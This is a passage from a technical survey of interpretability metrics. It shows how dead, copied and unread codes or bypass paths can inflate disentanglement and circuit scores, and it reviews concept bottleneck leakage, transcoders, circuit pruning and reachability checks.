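| z1, z2 and two dead codes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| z1, z2 and a copy of each | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

### Dead codes

A dead code is constant, so it has no correlation or mutual information with any factor and doesn't change MCC or MIG. It can't help the probe either, so its weight in DCI-D is 0. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal result as a one-to-one mapping between factors and codes, with dead units whenever there are more codes than factors.

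Completeness doesn't have this protection, because its logarithms have base L and dead codes increase L. Each factor in the example depends equally on c1 and c2, so its completeness is 1 − log 2/log L. This is 0 with two codes, 0.5 with four and 0.9 with 1,024, although all the added codes are constant.

The modularity formula divides zero by zero for a dead code, so the result depends on the software. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) gives such a code a score of 0, which lowers the average. Software that avoids the problem by adding a tiny constant to the denominator would give the code a 1, and 18 dead codes would then raise the mixed network's score from 0 to 0.9. Software that leaves dead codes out of the average would pass the test.

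Carbonneau and colleagues observed the downward effect in an experiment with a perfect representation of eight factors. They calculated the scores using information about fewer and fewer of the factors, so that the codes for the omitted factors looked dead. Most scores stayed at their maximum, but the modularity score fell. They recommend adding a safeguard from another score, such as DCI's weights.

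Pure-noise codes are a worse problem than constant ones. The modularity formula divides by the code's highest mutual information with any factor, so a code with a thousandth of a bit of information about one factor can score as well as a code with a whole bit. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) argues that this kind of normalisation makes both the modularity score and DCI's disentanglement score inaccurate and unstable.

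In a finite sample, a noise code always appears to carry a little information about a factor. If the factor has a values and the code is sorted into b bins, the expected amount over n samples is about (a − 1)(b − 1)/(2n) nats, so it grows with the number of values the factor can take. Cars3D, a standard set of car images, has 183 car types, 24 horizontal angles and 4 camera heights. A noise code will appear to carry about eight times as much information about the type as about the angle, so it will seem to encode mainly car type. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 10,000 samples and 20 bins, and with those settings a noise code should score about 0.99.

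*GDLAM* still reports the plain average, alongside DCI, which weights its codes. Its main results use a version that pools the information within each group of codes before applying the formula. With pooling, dead codes don't distort the score if their group also has live codes, but a group of only dead codes still counts as much as any other.

### Copies

If only one code carries a factor, copying that code reduces the factor's MIG to 0, because the copy ties with the original. Carbonneau and colleagues confirmed this with two copies of each factor and with four. MIG therefore fails the padding test, since merging the copies doesn't change what the network computes. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, consider the penalty too strong. A defender of MIG could fairly reply that it is meant to reward compact representations,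 and that the codes as they stand aren't compact.

DCI-D and the modularity score were both 1.0 in the same experiments, but completeness depended on the probe. It was 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It stayed at 1.0 with a lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, because the lasso keeps one copy and discards the rest.

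Copying selected codes can also raise a score. Suppose a network has two codes, z1 with a modularity score of 1 and c1 with a score of 0, so the average is 0.5. If z1 appears nine times, the average rises to 0.9. DCI-D resists this because the copies split the original's weight.

Duplicating a code can raise MCC because each code may match only one factor. Joshi and colleagues work through a case with three factors, where one code equals z1 and the other two both equal z2 + z3. If the factors are independent, the MCC is 0.80. Replacing the duplicate with a dead code would leave z2 or z3 without a match and lower the MCC to 0.57, although the codes would hold the same information.

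### Unread codes

The unread codes in the example raise all five scores. DCI's weights don't prevent this, because they measure how much the probe uses a code, and the probe isn't part of the network.

A better formula wouldn't solve this. Consider a second network with the same four codes as the padded network, whose later layers use z1 and z2 but not c1 or c2. Any score computed only from codes and factors must be the same for both networks, even though only one of them keeps its factors separate for later use. To distinguish them, the auditor has to find out which codes the later layers use.

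Someone can pad a network this way without knowing the factors. If they add 20 random mixtures of c1 and c2 to the mixed network and leave them unread, one will probably lie within a few degrees of z1 and another within a few degrees of z2. The MCC will typically exceed 0.99. Many networks have wide layers full of random-looking mixtures, so their scores could be inflated in a similar way without anyone intending it.

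### Stress tests with constructed codes

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of extra codes systematically. Instead of training networks, they built the codes directly from the factors, so that a misleading score could only be the fault of the score. Their main types of encoder (the part of a network that produces the codes) are:

| Type | Codes | Example with factors z1 and z2 |
|---|---|---|
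| E1 | One scaled copy of each factor | 2·z1, −z2 |
| E2 | One invertible curve of each factor | tanh(z1), z2³ |
| E3 | As many linear mixtures as factors | z1 + z2, z1 − z2 |
| E4 | Fewer codes than factors | z1 |
| E5 | Several scaled copies of each factor | 1.3·z1, −0.7·z2, 0.9·z1, −1.5·z2 |
| E6 | E2 plus curved mixtures | tanh(z1), z2³, z1·z2 |
| E7 | More linear mixtures than factors | four different mixtures |
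| E8 | A separate group of codes for each factor | sin z1, cos z1, sin z2, cos z2 |
| E9 | Random numbers | noise |

One of their four requirements is invariance to extra codes. If a larger encoder recovers the same factors as well as a smaller one, the two should get the same score, apart from an error that vanishes as the sample grows. This is close to a padding test, but it compares two constructed encoders rather than one network before and after an edit.

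They used five factors, 1,000 samples and up to ten codes per factor. For E7, where every code is a mixture, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 at 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 at ten. They report that MCC also inflates for mixed codes. Chance probably explains much of this. Among five random mixtures of five factors, the one closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.69 with it. Among 50, it is about 0.90. A probe can rely mainly on the codes that happen to be close to a factor, even though the encoder as a whole is as mixed as before.

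E8 had the opposite problem. Its codes keep the factors separate, and DCI-D correctly stayed near 1. But no single code is enough to recover a factor, so the MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten.

Only E5, plain copying, left all the main scores stable. These were MCC, DCI-D and R², the share of a factor's variation that a regression on all the codes can predict. This result doesn't rule out the increases described above, because MIG wasn't one of the main scores and E5 copies only codes that hold a single factor. R² can't detect mixing, because a regression can undo it. The paper's opening figure presents R² as robust to extra codes, but in the detailed results R² collapses for E6.

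The choice of probe can matter as much as the number of codes. Eastwood and colleagues scored the raw pixels of photographs of a robot arm, which are not disentangled. DCI-D was 0.22 with a small neural network as the probe and 0.84 with a random forest. A β-VAE, a model trained to separate factors, scored only 0.39 with a random forest. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) adds that DCI based on decision trees is highly sensitive to settings such as tree depth. An auditor running a padding test should therefore fix the probe and its settings in advance, and repeat the training to see how much the score varies between runs.

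### How noise scores on MCC

Codes of pure noise should score about 0. Joshi and colleagues report that MCC gives them 0.83 when there are half as many codes as samples. The cause is the search for the best match. An unrelated code and factor still have some correlation by chance, typically about 1/√n. The largest of L such correlations is roughly:

```
noise score = sqrt(2 * ln(L) / n)
```

For this case they list a predicted value of 0.48, which corresponds to 10 codes and 20 samples. They attribute the gap between this and the measured 0.83 to approximations in the formula, but those can't explain all of it. Over 20 samples, the best of ten chance correlations averages only about 0.42, and the MCC of noise can't average more than that. Their experiments held out a fifth of the data for testing the scores that need a probe. If they also computed MCC on only that fifth, which is four samples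 here, noise would score about 0.85, which may explain the measured value.

They conclude that the ratio of codes to samples controls the inflation, and warn against using MCC when it exceeds 0.1. Their formula doesn't support that rule, because the number of samples affects the result much more than the number of codes. At a ratio of one half, it gives 0.48 for 10 codes and 20 samples, but only 0.08 for 1,000 codes and 2,000 samples. One of their risky examples is a language model with 4,096 codes and a few hundred samples. For 400 samples the formula gives 0.20, which is too high to ignore but far below 0.83.

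Noise is therefore poor padding for testing MCC. With 1,000 samples, even a million noise codes would produce chance correlations of only about 0.17, too weak to replace the 0.71 matches in the worked example. Random mixtures of the real codes are effective padding at any sample size.

Carbonneau and colleagues found that DCI gave pure noise a disentanglement score above 0.3 when the probe was a lasso. DCI weights each code only by its importance relative to the other codes, so if every code is useless, the few that the lasso keeps by chance receive all the weight.

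### Repairs and their gaps

Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random or constant encoder with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples, and reporting the result next to the real one. This null baseline shows how much of a score chance could produce, and it suits other structural scores too. However, it doesn't expose unread codes. For the padded example with 1,000 samples, the baseline MCC would be about 0.05, which makes the 1.0 look excellent. A baseline of random mixtures would be harder to beat, but codes equal to the factors would still beat it.

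For encoders with more codes than factors, they advise using several scores and comparing with encoders of the same dimension. Matching the dimension removes the advantage a mixed encoder gains from having 50 codes instead of five, but two networks with four codes each can still differ in how many they use.

One-to-one matching prevents a metric from assigning several factors to the same code. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* describes a trained model in which the usual procedure assigned both size and colour to the same neuron, while one-to-one matching found a separate neuron for size. MCC already uses one-to-one matching, and in the worked example it selects exactly the two unread codes.

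The same paper proposes a more useful check, neuron knockout. It trains one classifier on all the codes and another on all except the factor's matched code, then subtracts the second accuracy from the first. In the mixed network, removing c1 lowers the accuracy for z1 from 100 to 75 percent, a difference of 0.25. After padding, the matched code is u1, and removing it doesn't lower the accuracy because c1 and c2 still determine z1. The difference falls to 0, so padding no longer raises the score. But the network that actually uses z1 and z2, and doesn't read c1 and c2, also gets 0.

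Another option is to delete dead codes before scoring. Kim and Mnih (2018) did this for their own score in *Disentangling by Factorising*, discarding codes whose distribution was the same for every input. Some other scores need a threshold for how informative a code must be to count, and Carbonneau and colleagues point out that there is no objective way to set it. Copies and unread codes pass any such threshold because they are informative.

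Deleting codes also carries a risk, because some scores don't fall when a factor disappears. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, MCC stayed at 1.0 with only one of ten factors left, because it averaged over only the matched pairs. They also prove that DCI-D stays at 1, although one of their plots shows it falling. Whether it falls depends on how the importances are scaled. Eastwood and colleagues rescale them to sum to 1 for every factor, so a missing factor still counts, whereas in the proof its importance can shrink to zero. A model that ignored the orientation of the shapes it was shown scored 100 percent on an older metric that Kim and Mnih criticise.

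A separate measure of information would catch these losses. *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) measures modularity and informativeness separately, because an encoder that gives the same output for every input is perfectly modular by the paper's definition but useless.

Julka and colleagues propose a score that limits the credit for copies. For each code, it measures what share of the available information about each factor the code carries, then subtracts the root mean square of the lower shares from the highest. It adds up the results for the codes that specialise in the same factor and limits each factor's total to 1. (The printed formula takes the larger of the total and 1, but according to the explanation it should take the smaller.) Dead codes add nothing, and copies of a perfect code cannot raise a total above 1. Copies of a mediocre code can still raise the score,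 since two codes that score 0.5 each bring their factor's total to 1. In the worked example, the unread codes raise this score from 0 to 1.

DCI-ES, the extended framework of Eastwood and colleagues, reports the size of the representation as a separate number:

```
S = K / L
```

S is 1 when there are as many codes as factors and falls as codes are added. Its companion, explicitness (E), measures how simple a probe can be and still predict the factors well. It is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other. Eastwood and colleagues introduced S because larger representations tend to do better on both informativeness and explicitness, as their autoencoders for the robot-arm photographs, which have seven factors, show:

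| Codes | Informativeness | Explicitness | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Going from 10 codes to 500 adds almost no information but raises explicitness from 0.72 to 0.93. Eastwood and colleagues explain that even a linear probe has more parameters when it has more codes as input. Someone who looked only at explicitness would prefer the largest autoencoder, but S shows the increase in size that came with the gain.

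S falls when codes are added, which can reveal padding but does not correct for it. The drop is the same whether the added codes are dead, copied, unread or essential, so 500 working codes get the same S as seven working codes and 493 dead ones. In the worked example, adding the two unread codes lowers S from 1 to 0.5, which at least gives a reader a reason to ask about them. But if the network already had two dead codes, S would be 0.5 from the start, and turning them into unread copies of the factors would raise the MCC from 0.71 to 1.0 without changing S.

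## Testing whether the scored part does the work

The unread codes in the previous section scored perfectly while the network computed its output from other variables. The same thing can happen to a whole component. It may be sparse, modular and neatly labelled, and it may even nudge the output, while another path carries most of the computation around it. Such a path is a bypass. In the simplest case the two contributions add up:

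```
output = scored part + bypass
```

In this form, the scored part can have any structure. For any function f and any tidy component s, a bypass that computes f − s makes the total exactly f, so a good structural score for s is no evidence about how the network computes f.

In the XOR network, for example, someone could add two units that each read one input and take over a tenth of h1's work:

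```
s = 0.1*ReLU(x1) + 0.1*ReLU(x2)
b = 0.9*h1 - 2*h2
y = s + b
```

When both inputs are between 0 and 1, x1 + x2 equals h1, so the output is the same as before. The two units in s perfectly encode the two inputs, and half of their incoming weights are zero. To test how much the output depends on them, an auditor can remove each part in turn, here by setting it to zero, and count how many of the four XOR inputs the network still gets right. The table treats outputs above 0.5 as 1. Its second row uses weights of 0.6 in s and 0.4·h1 in b.

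| Weights in s | Nothing removed | Scored part removed | Bypass removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The first network doesn't need the scored part, but the second needs both parts. Yet s has the same sparsity and MCC in both networks, because changing 0.1 to 0.6 creates no zeros and alters no correlations.

The auditor needs both removals. If each part computed XOR in full, removing either one alone would not hurt performance, and an auditor who ran only one test might wrongly conclude that the removed part was idle. The replacement value also affects the result. Zero may be a value the part never takes in normal use, so later layers can fail for reasons unrelated to the part's function. The alternatives are the part's average and its value on another input, and an auditor should report which one they used.

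### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the answer from them. It might find whiskers and a tail in a photograph and conclude that the animal is a cat. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions in sequence, an encoder g and a classifier f:

```
c = g(x)
y = f(c)
```

If the list of concepts c lacks something the task requires, task accuracy drops. Many designs therefore add a side channel z, a set of unnamed variables computed from the same input, so that y = f(c, z). In the extreme case, f depends only on z. The model can still predict the concepts perfectly, and a score computed from them would not change.

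*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this directly by running the model a second time in "bottleneck mode". This mode replaces z with values drawn from its distribution over the training data, so the side channel carries no information about the current input. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same prediction.

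They tested five designs on two datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of handwritten digits to be added in pairs. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the addition task, where the concepts contain everything needed, and even when the design's classifier was flexible enough to use them. When they penalised disagreement between the two modes, the flexible designs learned to add accurately without the side channel.

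The penalty can reduce accuracy only slightly on faces too. In a design with a linear classifier, accuracy at predicting whether a face looks young was 84.94 percent without the penalty and 84.75 percent with it. Many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed side-channel neurons without the penalty, but with it the large weights belonged to concepts such as gray hair.

Sometimes a model uses a side channel because its classifier is too simple. Debot and Marra give the example of XOR, which a linear classifier can't compute from two concepts even though they determine the answer. The side channel can hold "first and not second" and "second and not first", which the classifier can add to get XOR.

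The same example shows a weakness in SIS. If the classifier uses only the side channel, bottleneck mode gives the same prediction for all four inputs. That prediction matches the normal one on two of them, so the SIS is 50 percent even though the concepts don't affect the normal predictions. If 90 percent of such a model's normal predictions were "yes" and bottleneck mode always predicted "yes", the SIS would be 90 percent. An auditor should therefore correct for the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this, is 0 in both cases.

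Debot and Marra's margin of error is also too narrow. For an SIS of 60 percent on 1,000 test inputs, they give a range of 58 to 62 percent, but the inequality they cite gives roughly 56 to 64 percent.

A model without a side channel can still pass extra information through the concepts themselves, which is called leakage. Concept scores are usually continuous, so 0.91 and 0.93 can both mean "probably young" while the classifier uses the difference between them to infer something else. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

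*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. Task leakage occurs when a concept's internal representation has more mutual information with the answer than the concept's true label does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the representation has more mutual information with another concept than that label does.

Leakage needs other tests because it doesn't lower accuracy and has no separate path to switch off. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* starts with the concepts whose true labels are least correlated with the answer. It trains one simple classifier on those true labels and another on the model's predictions of the same concepts. If the second does much better, the predictions contain information that the labels don't. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead retrains a model with shuffled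 concepts. If the model depends on the concepts' meaning, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on CIFAR-100. Any accuracy above chance counts as leakage, and the paper's proposed model showed no sign of it.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the usual hostility to leakage is mistaken, because some leakage is benign provided that the model answers correctly when an expert supplies the true concepts, and one can train for that. Few real datasets label every concept that matters, and a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody labelled scales. A strict bottleneck then makes the model inaccurate and so of little use to the person correcting its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a leak-free model with missing concepts can't fully explain its predictions either.

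This is a good argument for building such models, but it doesn't justify treating concept quality as a measure of how well someone understands the prediction. The missing-concept argument also doesn't cover the addition task, where the models used the side channel although nothing was missing. Testing whether predictions improve when an expert corrects the concepts isn't conclusive either because, as Debot and Marra point out, a model can respond well to corrections and still keep a great deal of information about the answer in its side channel.

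### Skip transcoders

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing a layer's activity. It therefore imitates the block's computation.

Some evidence suggests that imitating the computation works better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model built so that each feed-forward output is a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder recovered vectors that were 52.6 percent more similar to the true ones than those from a sparse autoencoder, and the transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower.

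*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear path from input to output:

```
output = W2*TopK(W1*x + b1) + W_skip*x + b2
```

TopK keeps the k most active latents and sets the others to zero. The first term is the sparse part, and W_skip·x is the bypass.

The case for this design is reasonable. Part of what a feed-forward block does may be close to linear, and a single matrix can represent a linear map exactly, which a handful of latents switching on and off would imitate clumsily. Mathematicians also have good tools for analysing matrices. The researchers found that the skip path improved the approximation "at no cost to interpretability scores".

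Those scores rate only the latents, so they could stay high however much of the computation the skip path took over. In Pythia-160M, one of the models tested, the vectors have 768 entries, so W_skip has about 590,000 weights without a description. The researchers left a deeper analysis of the path for future work.

The removal test from the start of this section applies here unchanged. Suppose the full transcoder accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the block's output, and still accounts for 75 percent when every latent is held at its average. The latents then contribute 15 percentage points, and a claim that most of them have clear descriptions applies to those 15 points. The auditor should also train a linear map alone, because the transcoder's two paths were trained together and the split between their contributions may be arbitrary. If the linear map reaches 80 percent, only 10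 points require the latents.

This baseline is especially important when someone uses the descriptions to run the model. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) trains a skip transcoder with 32 active latents on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. A language model then reads each latent's description and predicts whether the latent is active and how strongly. Even if every prediction were useless, W_skip would still compute its part of the transcoder's output. The descriptions should therefore be credited only with the improvement over a version that keeps the skip path and holds the latents constant.

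### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent (usually called a feature in this work) reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. Researchers at Anthropic use a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* to build a replacement model, in which the transcoder stands in for the original feed-forward blocks. They then trace which features influence which others on a given prompt.

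Several layers in a row often strengthen the same feature, and a separate transcoder for each layer would represent it repeatedly. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it once because its features can write to many layers, so the traced circuit is much smaller. But this also lets an early feature write the result of a later step directly, bypassing the features that should have computed it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, demonstrates this on a network whose mechanism the researchers set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with inputs of −1 or 1, in two steps:

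```
e = ReLU(a - b - 1)
f = ReLU(b - a - 1)
g = ReLU(c - d - 1)
h = ReLU(d - c - 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h - 1)
```

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer contains only i, which is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table, reproducing both layers perfectly with eight first-layer features and no active second-layer features. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four detected cases where one of the XORs is false.

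In the original network, cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the computation, so the network does use the second step. Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and the second layer's transcoder correctly read e, f, g and h.

Training favors the shortcut because the objective penalizes activating another feature but adds little penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. Some versions add no penalty for the extra layers. Others penalize the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together, which grows with the square root of their number if the vectors are equally long. A feature that writes such vectors to nine layers therefore incurs three times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty.

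The evidence from real language models is only indirect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, almost all of the traced influence on the output came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while in the per-layer version it came roughly evenly from all layers.

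The researchers also traced how Gemma continues a well-known software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer circuit contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The researchers found no such features in the cross-layer circuit, which looked like pure memorisation.

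*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* concedes that nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism, so the cross-layer version's account of the licence could be correct. A lookup table is also much easier to learn for 16 inputs than for ordinary text. The paper's preferred remedy, which it doesn't test, is a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to. A reader who tried this on the language model Qwen 3 reported little change in how features were distributed over the layers. This informal evidence suggests that the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

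Per-layer transcoders can fail too. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs by a different mechanism. Its example is the absolute value of a number, which two units can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Checking only the outputs would miss both failures. The auditor has to intervene on the original network at the step the circuit leaves out and see whether the behaviour persists.

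### Counting the edges of a circuit

Circuit size looks like a better score than whole-network sparsity because it counts only the parts a task requires. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) counts edges, arguing that a smaller graph is easier to interpret, and prefers the sparser of two circuits that do the task equally well.

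Gao and colleagues use the edge count as their main interpretability measure. Each of their 20 Python tasks is a choice between two continuations, and a circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 percent. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads from or writes to the model's main channels. Every node outside the circuit stays at its average over the training data. The edges are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. The score is the geometric mean of the 20 edge counts, which keeps one large circuit from dominating.

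The roughly 16-fold advantage of sparse models over dense ones held at every target loss the researchers tried. Dead units and islands can't change this kind of edge count, but copies can, because a task may need both halves of a split neuron.

Gao and colleagues also made both removals described at the start of this section, treating the circuit as the scored part and the rest of the model as the bypass. The circuit alone could do the task, and the model did it badly without the circuit's few nodes.

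Their strongest evidence comes from predictions about the unpruned model. One circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average, and a stray open bracket in a comment should raise it. Both changes made the unpruned model err as predicted.

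The number of edges still depends heavily on what one counts. In a simplified drawing, the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. But the channels it uses have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components the description leaves out have another 1,217. To get the short description, the researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, an operation their pruning algorithm can't perform. They warn that rescaling can hide overlapping computations if used freely.

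Their models include a deliberate bypass, a dense table with an entry for every pair of tokens (the pieces of text the model reads). The table adds a contribution to the output that depends only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which. This bypass is easy to understand, and it can't solve a task such as choosing the right closing quote, because the contexts differ only in the opening quote, which comes before the latest token.

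### How pruning can invent a circuit

Jacob Drori (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. The three tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" to match a name, between "him" and "her" in a sentence with two names, and between a full stop and a question mark. Drori measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks, but only two of them did on the punctuation task. The circuits also looked interpretable.

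Drori then made a nonsense version of the first task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 percent of the time. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but that difference is too small to make a small circuit convincing on its own.

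A search that selects circuits only by task performance can put together a mechanism that the model never used. This can happen because there are more than 10^87 ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and because removing a node changes what the remaining nodes receive. Searching through all possible removals for one that gives the desired answer is closer to training a new model than to testing a part chosen in advance.

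Several of Drori's circuits showed signs of this. One node responded negatively to female names in the pruned model but positively to male names in the original. Another detected questions only after pruning. One attention head picked out the name in the sentence in the original model but attended equally to every word in the pruned model. The circuit worked only because the nodes it kept were nearly inactive except at names.

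Pruned circuits could also generalise differently from the model. In the task with two names, the right pronoun matches the first name, but the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target. Many of those 77 circuits had found this wrong rule. On new sentences with two names of the same gender, they gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the original model gave it 81 percent on average.

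Setting removed nodes to zero during pruning makes circuits look smaller than they should. It usually gave much smaller circuits than setting the nodes to their average. With averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. Drori used zeros for most of the study because the circuits were smaller, but later thought averages might have been more faithful.

The second choice concerns normalisation. Removing nodes shrinks the activity in the model's channels, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number, as it does when someone adds zero channels. This amplifies the remaining nodes, so a few can make up for many missing ones. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the original model, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the divisor is more principled, but it didn't reliably make the circuits faithful. They generalised better to sentences with two names of the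 same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

Some nodes in these circuits act only as constants. In the pronoun circuit, some outputs of a feed-forward block have no incoming connections from the rest of the circuit, so they add the same amount for every input. They still count as nodes, although they process no information.

These results count against the pruning method, and Drori says that they have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. They may not apply in full to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who replaced removed nodes with averages, because most of Drori's examples come from replacing them with zeros. But Gao and colleagues did let the normalisation adjust, and they refitted the scale of the final outputs after pruning. They accept that averages are an imperfect test and that a stricter one, which their circuits mostly don't pass,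 would replace each removed node by its values on other inputs.

### Dead ends and fewer weights

Vision circuits contain similar leftovers. In the single-feature circuits that Hamblin and colleagues extracted, some of the surviving filters were dead ends, with no path back to the image or forward to the feature. Pruning completely disconnected 81 percent of the circuits at the most extreme setting, which kept a thousandth of the relevant kernels, and 6 percent when it kept a hundredth.

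Other filters had lost all their kernels but still had a bias, so they behaved like the constants in Drori's circuits. Hamblin and colleagues delete such filters, along with their biases, before drawing a circuit. This usually has little effect on the feature and occasionally brings the circuit closer to the original.

Counting weights can mislead even when a circuit has no leftovers. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned 70 or 90 percent of the weights from a vision transformer, which classifies images. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about that class. To limit the normalisation effect that Drori described, the procedure never lets the divisor fall below its value in the full model. It also trims circuits to the same level of agreement with their models before comparing them.

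The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those of the original. But removing 70 percent of all weights leaves 3.3 times fewer, and removing 90 percent leaves 10 times fewer, so the circuits shrank slightly less than the models did. Counted in nodes, they didn't shrink at all:

| Model | Circuit size, share of all nodes | Circuit weights, share of surviving weights |
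|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 22.8% |
| 70 percent of weights removed | 15.8% | 24.2% |
| 90 percent of weights removed | 15.8% | 24.9% |

Individual features were no clearer after 70 percent pruning either. Features from sparse autoencoders were slightly worse at telling classes apart. Single neurons also got worse, but less than when Zhang gave the original model the same extra training without pruning it.

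Pruning hadn't made the circuits any simpler, but they did capture what each class depends on. Zhang removed 70 percent of the weights without retraining, then put back only those inside each class's circuit. This undid 93 percent of the damage to the classes. Putting back equally many weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes undid at most 42 percent.

An edge count therefore has the same problem as a sparsity score. Suppose a circuit has ten nodes in each of two neighbouring layers. In a dense model it has 100 edges, but if nine tenths of the weights are zero, the same 20 nodes have about 10 edges. This could account for part of the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found. However, they trained the models they compared separately, so their sparse models didn't inherit the dense model's nodes. Drori's node counts suggest some of the advantage on the pronoun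 tasks is real. Zhang's explanation is that a model trained with few weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation already in place.

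## Finding and removing inert structure

To compute an effective score, an auditor has to find the inert parts first, and no single test finds them all. The six steps below start with the cheapest. Algebraic reduction is also cheap, but it comes last because it relies on what the earlier steps establish. The running example is the XOR network with six useless units:

```
y = h1 - h2 - h3      h3 is a copy of h2; together they carry its weight of -2
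    + 0*u             u = ReLU(x2), unread
    + 4*s             s = ReLU(-x1 - x2 - 1), silent
    + 3*k - 6         k = ReLU(2), constant
    + 5*p - 5*q       p = q = ReLU(x1), a cancelling pair
```

This network has 24 weights, a quarter of them zero. Without the padding it has 6 weights, none of them zero.

### Reachability

A weight can carry information from the input to the output only if it lies on a path between them. One sweep forward and one sweep back find all such weights:

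```
forward:   from_input(j) = true if j is an input, or if some unit i with
           from_input(i) has a nonzero weight to j
backward:  to_output(i)  = true if i is an output, or if i has a nonzero
           weight to some unit j with to_output(j)
keep the weight from i to j if it is nonzero, from_input(i) and to_output(j)
```

In the example, u has no path to the output, so the auditor can delete it. No path leads from the inputs to k, so k is constant, and deleting it requires changing the output bias from −6 to 0.

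Vysogorets and Kempe get the same information by arithmetic. They make every weight positive, remove the activation functions, set all inputs to 1 and multiply each weight by the derivative of the summed outputs with respect to it. This product is zero exactly when the weight lies on no path from input to output. In deep networks these products can become numerically unstable, which the true-or-false version avoids.

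The search takes seconds and needs no data, but it finds only padding disconnected by weights that are exactly zero, so it removes nothing from a dense network. Treating small weights as zeros is unreliable because a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is inert. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) identified connections that provably do nothing and found that ordinary pruning by size would have removed some of them only after deleting 99 percent of all connections.

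### Activation statistics

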